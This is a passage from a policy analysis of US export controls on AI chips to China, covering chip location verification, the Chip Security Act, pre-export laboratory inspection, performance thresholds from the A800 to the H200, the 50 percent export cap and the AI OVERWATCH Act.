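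To catch customers who split their work among several providers, Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud. American banks do this under American law, but a Chinese cloud company would need both a reason to report its own customers to the US government and permission from the Chinese government.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining methods. Delay checks would run continuously, video would follow up on odd results, and inspectors would travel only for serious cases. This is sensible for Malaysia or Singapore, but in China every stage depends on the cooperation of the party BIS is trying to check.

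### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers watch their chips' performance across several data centres and can indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

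The delay check is reasonably well developed. Avellar and Grunewald note that a basic version has already worked on the H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H200. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a version that uses Nvidia servers as landmarks. This version will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the software can track processors for US government audits.

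This change is useful because Megaspeed was this kind of company. But a requirement limited to neoclouds leaves out manufacturers, universities and other organizations that buy chips for their own use, and a front company could claim to be one of those. It would also do little about chips that have already disappeared, because their owners have no reason to install the software. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the results, since it could lose a customer each time it reports a missing chip. If BIS relies on Fleet Intelligence, it should be able to see the raw measurements and run some of the landmarks itself.

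### BIS's capacity to check abroad

BIS has long sent officers to see whether exported goods are where they should be. In the early 2020s, it made on the order of a thousand such checks a year, on goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts. The same officers have to divide their time between AI chips and all these other goods.

The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. Even if Congress provides it, Avellar and Grunewald expect BIS to remain short of resources, partly because its technology is outdated. BIS says it hired at least 90 enforcement officers in 2026, which should help, but it hasn't said how many will work abroad. Avellar and Grunewald therefore favour methods that companies and private auditors can carry out.

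In China, BIS arranges its visits through the Chinese commerce ministry under a 2004 understanding between the two governments. The ministry can therefore delay or refuse a visit, and the company usually knows that inspectors are coming. BIS can respond under a policy it adopted in October 2022. If a check has not taken place within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS puts the company on a warning list called the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, the company can be moved to the Entity List, which would cut it off from most American technology.

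That threat would worry Alibaba more than a new company with nothing to lose. But even a modest visit can be useful. BIS can check a buyer's premises before it grants a licence, and an officer at New Matrix's registered address would have found the unfinished building that reporters found later. That visit wouldn't have required access to a data centre or customer records.

### The Chip Security Act

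The Chip Security Act would require some of these checks. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. By July, it was one of three chip bills reported to be going into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three.

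The bills survived anyway. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December to include them in the defence bill. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Neither chamber had voted on it at that point, though the House could vote that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the tracking requirements have a good chance of becoming law.

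The details below come from the version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered as an amendment to the House defence bill in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). The negotiators may have changed some of them.

Under this version, every AI data-centre chip sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Commerce Secretary could accept any of four kinds:

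- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that every chip is accounted for
- delay-based location checks using a trusted landmark
- anything else that the Secretary decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The Secretary could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. A large American cloud company in Germany might only have to sign a statement, while a new company in Malaysia might need delay checks and visits.

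The schedule is slow:

| Step | Deadline | If the bill became law in late December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which mechanisms to use | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Draft regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required on exported chips | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First review of possible improvements | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Improved mechanisms, if the Secretary wants them | Up to 2 years after the review | As late as December 2030 |

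*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic with no legal training, compares the original bill with the version the committee approved in March. The original was faster, giving the Secretary 180 days to require mechanisms, and it made the later improvements compulsory if the Secretary found them appropriate.

The June version is weaker than the March one in at least one other way. The March version required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June version, the rule "may" include that duty. Without it, a company could learn that 500 chips had stopped responding and not have to tell BIS.

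Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which would give a cheater time to prepare, instead of random or short-notice ones. The criticism of the wording is fair, but the Secretary could still require surprise visits, so the regulations will matter more than the word "periodic".

Huizenga's bill includes several concessions to industry. It doesn't direct the Secretary to require an off switch, a function that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, or physical changes to hardware. It also sets no requirements for chips inside the United States, so a smuggler who bought from an American dealer would start with untracked chips. The Secretary could waive the requirements after finding, among other things, that they put an undue burden on American competitiveness. A waiver would need 30 days' notice to Congress and a detailed quantitative justification.

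The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, recalled that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account.

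Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation isn't strong evidence. Nvidia's public work on location checks is better support for his claim. The industry's objection applies to only some of the options, because audits and signed statements involve no new technology. The objection might be stronger for a smaller chipmaker without a landmark network, though such a company could ask to use one of the other options.

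Some supporters have also overstated what the bill requires. American Compass describes it as requiring location verification technology, but Huizenga's version would let the Secretary accept audits and signed statements without ever requiring a delay check. An administration that disliked the law could therefore comply with it while changing very little.

The bill would also do more about smuggling than about the licensed H200s, because a mechanism only has to detect illegal diversion to a country such as China, and licensed H200s are allowed to be there. Audits at the buyer's site could find useful records, but only if China let the auditors in.

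### The laboratory as a place to register chips

Most of these methods rely on a record of which chips went to which buyer. The pre-export inspection is a convenient time to make that record, because the chips are together in the United States with an independent technician present. The laboratory could contribute in four ways.

An inspection could start by recording each chip's identity. Besides noting serial numbers, a technician could read the public half of the cryptographic key from each running chip. The public half is enough to check a chip's signature later, so the laboratory would never need the secret half. The record would link each chip to a licence, a buyer and a site. Site inspectors could then bring their own list instead of relying on the buyer's, and BIS could choose chips to recall.

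Reading the keys takes longer than scanning labels because the chips must be switched on. An order of 10,000 H200s might come on 1,250 boards of eight. If each board took 15 minutes and the laboratory could handle ten at once, the job would take a little over 31 hours. Nvidia could instead supply the same information from its own records in an afternoon, and the laboratory could confirm it on the chips it was already testing, which would be nearly as good and much cheaper.

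The laboratory could also confirm that a chip's location feature works, since the laboratory's own location is known. If a landmark is 300 kilometres away, no genuine reply should arrive in less than about 3 milliseconds. If the fastest replies take 5 milliseconds, the other 2 come from the route and the chip's processing. Measuring the processing time separately would allow a more precise distance limit in later checks. The laboratory might have nothing to test at present, because Nvidia's feature will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, which the January 2026 rule doesn't cover.

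Recording the firmware version matters because the delay check depends on firmware, and an owner who could load an older version might remove the check. The laboratory should record the version it finds, and the chip should reject anything older or unsigned. This is better than freezing the version permanently, because the maker must be able to fix security flaws. A later check could then require the chip to report its firmware version along with its location.

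Finally, the laboratory could put numbered seals on the boxes to cover part of the period before installation, when delay checks can't locate a chip. BIS could cover more of that period by setting a deadline, perhaps 90 days after export, for each chip to send its first signed reply from where it is installed. A chip that missed the deadline might only be in storage, but BIS would know which buyer to ask.

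The January 2026 rule requires none of these steps. BIS could add all of them through the terms of individual licences, without a new law, but there is no public sign that it has.

BIS could register chips without a laboratory by ordering Nvidia to file a list of serial numbers with every export, and for most shipments the list would be accurate. The laboratory adds an independent check that the list matches the chips in the shipment. This check matters most when the exporter is a small reseller that BIS has little reason to trust.

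The larger problem is that a register useful against smugglers would have to include the chips sold to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and no laboratory inspects those chips. Huizenga's amendment would allow the Commerce Secretary to keep such a record, with each chip's location and current user, and to demand the information from anyone who makes, sells or guards the chips. But it wouldn't oblige the Secretary to do so, and Rehman reasonably argues that it should.

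Even a register limited to China would help investigators trace diverted chips. If they found an H200 in a military laboratory or at a reseller, they could look up its serial number to see which buyer had received it, then hold that buyer's next delivery.

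## Inspection compared with limits on chip performance

Every check described so far, before or after export, starts with a chip that BIS has agreed to let out of the country. A performance threshold applies earlier, as a limit on a chip's specifications that determines whether an exporter needs a licence, or how willing BIS will be to grant one. The laboratory then checks only that a shipment matches what the exporter declared, so if BIS sets the limit too high, even a perfect inspection will pass chips that do harm.

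### How BIS moved the limits from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, BIS used both measures because advanced AI needs fast chips and fast links between them. But a maker could escape the rule by lowering either figure below its threshold.

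Nvidia's A800 and H800 were versions of the restricted A100 and H100 with the same peak computing speed but a slower link between accelerators. The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit. The Congressional Research Service gives the reduced link speed as 400 gigabytes per second for both chips, while CSIS gives 300 for the H800. Both figures are well below 600 gigabytes per second.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test and added one for performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its die area in square millimetres. Without such a test, a company could split one restricted chip into two smaller ones, each below the TPP limit, and the buyer could link them. Splitting a chip halves both its TPP and its area, so the density stays the same.

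After the 2023 change, the rules still restricted any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its density, and applied lower TPP limits only to denser chips. CSIS's description of the change as a cut in the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600 is therefore a little too simple. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fitted between these limits. It was an H100 with most of its computing capacity switched off, which left a TPP of 2,368 on a die of 814 square millimetres, a density of about 2.9.

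| Chip | Specifications that counted | Limit at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | TPP 4,992; link speed 400 GB/s | Restricted at TPP 4,800 together with interconnect of 600 GB/s | Allowed until the 2023 change |
| H800 | TPP 15,832; link speed 300 or 400 GB/s | The same | Allowed until the 2023 change |
| H20 | TPP 2,368; density 2.9 | Restricted at TPP 4,800, at 2,400 with density 1.6, or at 1,600 with density 3.2 | Allowed until April 2025 |
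| H200 | TPP 15,832; DRAM bandwidth 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case review below TPP 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
| MI325X | TPP 20,919; DRAM bandwidth about 6,000 GB/s | The same | Case-by-case review |

The 2023 limits ignored memory bandwidth, and the H20 had plenty of it, about 4,000 gigabytes per second. This matters most when a chip runs a finished model. To produce each piece of a reply for a single user, the chip has to read through the model's weights. If the weights take up 40 gigabytes, an H20 can read them at most 100 times a second and an H200 at most 120 times. On that task the H20 has 83 percent of the H200's speed, with only 15 percent of its TPP. (The gap widens when a chip serves many users at once, because it can then use each reading of the weights for several replies.)

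In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, although the chip was still below the published limits. The government allowed sales again in August.

BIS uses the January 2026 figures only to decide how it reviews an application, not whether the exporter needs a licence. The figures are also far higher than the earlier limits. The H200 has 3.3 times the TPP that triggered restrictions in 2023, and the MI325X has almost 4.4 times. BIS seems to have set the 2026 figures to fit chips that already existed, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia designed chips to fit under BIS's limits.

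### What a laboratory would have found in an H800

If the testing requirement had existed in early 2023, an H800 would have passed. A laboratory would have measured the same computing speed as an H100's and a slower link, as Nvidia declared, and the chips would have left for China with an accurate certificate. Later that year, BIS decided that the chip was too powerful to sell there, so the error was in the limit, which no hardware test could have corrected. By then Chinese companies had been buying H800s for months, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used them for its language model.

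A laboratory might still have been useful under the 2022 rule, because the threshold relied on accurate figures. CSIS points out that manufacturers could understate a chip's interconnect speed, or sell the chip with a "configurable" speed that the buyer could change. A laboratory could also have examined the H20, since its low TPP depended on buyers being unable to switch the idle parts back on.

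Inspectors would have much less to find in the H200, because it is the standard American product, with no special restrictions for China, and Nvidia has little reason to misdescribe it. Inspection is therefore most useful alongside a strict performance threshold, which pushes chipmakers to sell deliberately weakened versions. The government introduced inspection when it loosened the threshold and made weakened versions unnecessary.

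### The two tools side by side

| | Performance threshold | Pre-export inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What it prevents | Licensed sales of chip models above the limit | Shipment of a stronger chip than the exporter declared |
| Reliance on the buyer's honesty | None for chips BIS refuses; heavy for chips it allows | None for the test; the test reveals nothing about the buyer |
| Cost to enforce | Low for each model, but smuggling needs policing | Testing and delay for each shipment |
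| Ease of designing around | Fairly easy if the limit leaves out something useful | Hard with a simple swap; easier with a removable limit |
| Effect on total computing power | Large if BIS refuses chips above a low limit | Very small |

The greatest advantage of a strict performance threshold is that when BIS blocks chip sales to a Chinese cloud company, it doesn't have to know whether the company screens its customers. Once BIS allows a chip, it has to rely on the buyer's account of who will use the chip and for what.

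A threshold also takes little work to apply to a new product. Officials can calculate a model's TPP once, from its datasheet, and use the result for every sale, while a laboratory has to test each shipment. But a ban makes smuggling more profitable, so BIS has to spend more on catching smugglers, which offsets some of the savings.

BIS has been slow to respond when chipmakers design around a threshold. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around the limit, she would "control it the very next day", according to CSIS. BIS had taken about a year to restrict the A800 and H800. Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023, and the government restricted it 17 months later. The Congressional Research Service says companies can often anticipate a new control and stockpile before it takes effect. China has encouraged this through a 2020 antitrust decision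 that obliges Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips.

The January 2026 rule makes redesign harder because it covers only chips already on sale in America and ties exports of a chip to its American sales. But the requirement that a chip already be on sale appears only in the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, not in the codified text, so an exporter might contest it. A company could then design a new chip with a TPP of 20,900, sell it in America first, and apply to export it, and a laboratory would easily certify it.

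### How permitted chips add up

BIS applies its performance limits to one chip at a time, but AI developers use chips by the thousand. The time needed to train a model is roughly:

days = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × 86,400)

An H200's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about 990 trillion operations per second, and an H20's is about 148 trillion. A useful yardstick for the total is 10²⁶ operations. In January 2025, the Biden administration chose that figure as the point above which it would restrict exports of a closed model's weights, in a rule that the Trump administration later withdrew. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak, the training run takes:

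| Chips in the cluster | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 292 days | 1,955 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 196 days |
| 150,000 | 19 days | 130 days |

BIS licensed 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries. If all were H200s and Tencent could put them in one cluster, it could complete such a run in under three weeks, even though every chip would be below the January limits.

These time estimates are optimistic because chips in a large cluster sit idle some of the time waiting for data from one another, so doubling the number of chips doesn't quite halve the time. Weaker chips also cost more to house and power, since a developer needs about 6.7 H20s to match one H200's TPP. A developer can partly solve these problems by spending more money. CSIS describes using many weaker chips as inefficient but effective, and says BIS lowered its limits in 2023 partly because BIS had underestimated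 this approach.

The H200 is particularly good for clusters because it has Nvidia's full link speed, which the January rule doesn't limit.

### The 50 percent cap

The rule limits quantity separately, by capping exports to China and Macau at 50 percent of American sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security words the cap in two ways. The introduction to the rule compares shipments of "the product" to China and Macau with shipments of the same product to American users. The binding text compares the "aggregate TPP" of the exports with the aggregate TPP of "the same advanced computing commodities" shipped to American users, counting from when the chips first went on sale in the United States until the exporter applies.

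For a single model, the two versions set the same cap. If American users have received 1.7 million H200s, China can have up to 850,000, whether BIS counts chips or adds up their TPP. The difference could matter if one application covers several models. An exporter might argue that the binding text lets it add up the American sales of every model on its application and use the whole allowance for the best chip. If the application included the H100, that could roughly double the number of H200s allowed. The words "the same" count against this reading, and BIS probably meant each model to have its own cap, but the introduction makes this clearer than the binding text does.

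BIS also has to count the total shipped, because several companies may sell H200s to China and none of them necessarily knows what the others have shipped. Two exporters could each honestly report that there was room under the cap and together exceed it, and a laboratory inspecting one shipment couldn't detect this.

CNAS reached its estimate that the cap would allow almost 900,000 H200-equivalents as follows:

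1. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million chips of the H100 and H200 generation by the end of 2025, of which CNAS took 2 million to be H200s.
2. About 85 percent went to American users, or 1.7 million. Half of that is 850,000.
3. AMD had sold MI325Xs with the computing power of 97,000 H200s. The same steps give about 41,000 more.

The total is about 890,000. The least certain inputs are the number of H200s, which CNAS inferred partly from when the chip went on sale, and the American share, which it took from data on where the world's AI supercomputers were in early 2025. If the American share were 75 percent, the total would fall to about 790,000. CNAS expected the cap to rise only slightly, because American buyers had moved on to newer chips.

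CNAS's higher estimate, 2.3 million H200-equivalents, assumed that the government would allow every chip below the January limits, including the H100. CNAS thought this less likely because officials had an incentive to favour the two chips that carry the 25 percent tariff. The number of chips BIS had approved by May fits the lower estimate, so the cap probably did much more than the laboratory to limit what China could buy.

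### The dispute over selling H200-class chips

The case for a strict threshold rests mainly on the quantity of chips. CNAS's figure for China's own output in 2026, the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, is an average of two forecasts. CNAS's method implies that the lower forecast is about 230,000 H200-equivalents and the higher one about 550,000. Permitted imports would be 3.9 times China's own production under the lower forecast and 1.6 times under the higher one, a large addition in either case.

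Supporters of strict limits also argue that sales to China use up scarce manufacturing capacity. TSMC makes the H200 with the same process and packaging as the better Blackwell chips, and its chief executive said before the rule came out that its most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. One major maker of high-bandwidth memory had sold out for 2026, and another could meet only half to two-thirds of its main customers' demand. The exporter has to certify that its Chinese orders won't delay American ones, and CNAS finds it hard to see how anyone could do so credibly. This objection is strong for newly made chips but weaker for any H200s Nvidia already had in its warehouses.

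Another argument is that chipmakers would use the H200 decision as a precedent to ask to export Blackwell chips, as CNAS expected. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls AI chips "strategic technologies" and "not ordinary exports" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*.

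However, a strict threshold has never kept out all the restricted chips. If smugglers supplied about a third of China's AI computing power, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, they got a lot of chips past the earlier bans. The bans may still have had some effect, because Chinese developers remained short of chips. The requests for 3.4 million chips also suggest a shortage, even if some companies asked for more than they needed.

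Supporters of conditional sales see the trade as a source of money and influence. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, American chipmakers win back lost sales and the Treasury collects a 25 percent tariff. At $30,000 a chip, the tariff on 890,000 H200s would be about $6.7 billion, but the sales Nvidia has reported would have produced less than a tenth of that.

The second supposed benefit is dependence. If Chinese developers build their software around Nvidia's chips, they will find it harder to switch, and Washington can threaten to cut them off. The Congressional Research Service reports this view alongside the objection that China already aims for self-reliance and squeezes out foreign firms as its own improve. Past experience supports the objection. China adopted its national plan for a leading chip industry in 2014, years before the American restrictions on AI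 chips. American sales of chipmaking equipment to China then rose from $1.4 billion that year to $6.8 billion in 2021, and China used the equipment to develop its own industry. The comparison is imperfect because this equipment helps a country make chips, which an H200 doesn't. But years of open trade evidently didn't persuade Beijing to rely on American suppliers.

The argument that the limits help Chinese rivals is stronger. When American companies can't sell, Huawei gets the orders, and with them the money and experience to improve. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that the restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market nearly in half. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports in favour of domestic chips also support the argument, since it would have little reason to impose them unless it thought unrestricted sales would hurt Huawei.

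The same behaviour also limits what the policy can achieve. CNAS reports that Chinese officials told companies not to buy H200s "unless necessary" and discussed exemptions for research. If Beijing admits American chips only where Chinese ones fall short, China gets the computing power it lacks and Huawei keeps most of its customers. The United States can't prevent this by raising the threshold, because China is now the one limiting sales.

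The size of the harm also depends on how fast others add computing power. CNAS, which opposes the sales, accepts that the American lead would still grow if exports stayed fixed while American computing power kept tripling each year. A shipment that equals a large share of American capacity today would equal a third of that share a year later. By this reasoning, selling a fixed number of ageing chips is a tolerable risk, but letting the performance threshold rise with each new generation is not.

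Few H200s reached China in 2026, so neither side's predictions have been properly tested. The evidence so far favours the critics on computing power and somewhat favours supporters of the sales on Huawei. It offers little support for the claims about revenue or dependence.

### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would change

Congress may soon take part of the decision away from BIS. Brian Mast introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. The bill would require BIS to send each proposed licence for an advanced chip to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it. In that time Congress could pass a joint resolution to block the sale. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compared this to how Congress reviews arms sales.

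Congress would probably struggle to block a sale, because a joint resolution needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and a president whose administration wants to approve the sale is unlikely to sign. The notice may be more useful, because BIS would have to disclose the buyer, the number of chips and all the licence conditions. That might have drawn attention to New Matrix's unfinished office before BIS approved the company. The conditions would also show whether BIS had set a minimum sample for the laboratory.

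The House version uses the 2023 limits on TPP and density and adds a memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second. The added limit covers the H20, which the 2023 limits did not. The House version doesn't require any laboratory testing.

In April, three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a Senate version, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which divides chips into two groups. "Covered" chips meet roughly the same limits as in the House bill and include the H200 and MI325X. "Restricted" chips are the stronger ones among these, with either a TPP of at least 21,000, the same figure as in the January rule, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. The density test would catch many attempts to sell a piece of a Blackwell chip as a smaller product. The H200's density is about 19, below that threshold.

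The Senate bill addresses redesign by setting a lower limit for new chips. Any chip that first went on the market after 1 January 2026 counts as restricted if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at a lower TPP if it is dense enough. A company could no longer design a new chip with a TPP just below 21,000 and expect it to be treated like the H200.

For the H200, the most important requirement may be that BIS certify to Congress that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" ensure the buyer has not supported, and will not support, China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. BIS would also have to state that the US government has no information suggesting otherwise. That would be very hard to say about Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu or BYD, all of which the Defense Department lists as companies that work with the Chinese military. An honest official might have to refuse most of the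 large buyers that BIS has already approved, even though the chips they want are below the performance limit.

Both versions would cancel existing licences for covered chips. BIS would then have to refuse new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy on AI and chip exports. The House version sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration that wanted to resume sales could write it quickly.

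The bill's progress has depended as much on politics as on its details. Mast scheduled a committee vote for 21 January despite opposition from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). In July lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defence bill, together with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains. In the United States, Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should leave such additions out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American chip industry.

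Two events in November helped the bill's supporters. Newly released licensing records showed how many chips the administration had approved for Chinese companies, and Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026) found members of both parties calling for tighter limits. Lawmakers were also questioning whether Nvidia's leaders had obeyed export law, after revelations about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang has told Congress that he shared no sensitive information. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that this criticism pushed lawmakers to back a package that had been in development for months.

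The defence bill that negotiators released on 8 December takes language from all three acts, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, or until about mid-2028 if it became law in December. The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Neither a performance limit nor a laboratory test can control remote access.

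The H200 appears to be outside the 18-month ban, though any new duty to notify Congress could still delay its licences. The negotiators may also have changed the terms of the Senate bill. As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted on the agreed text.
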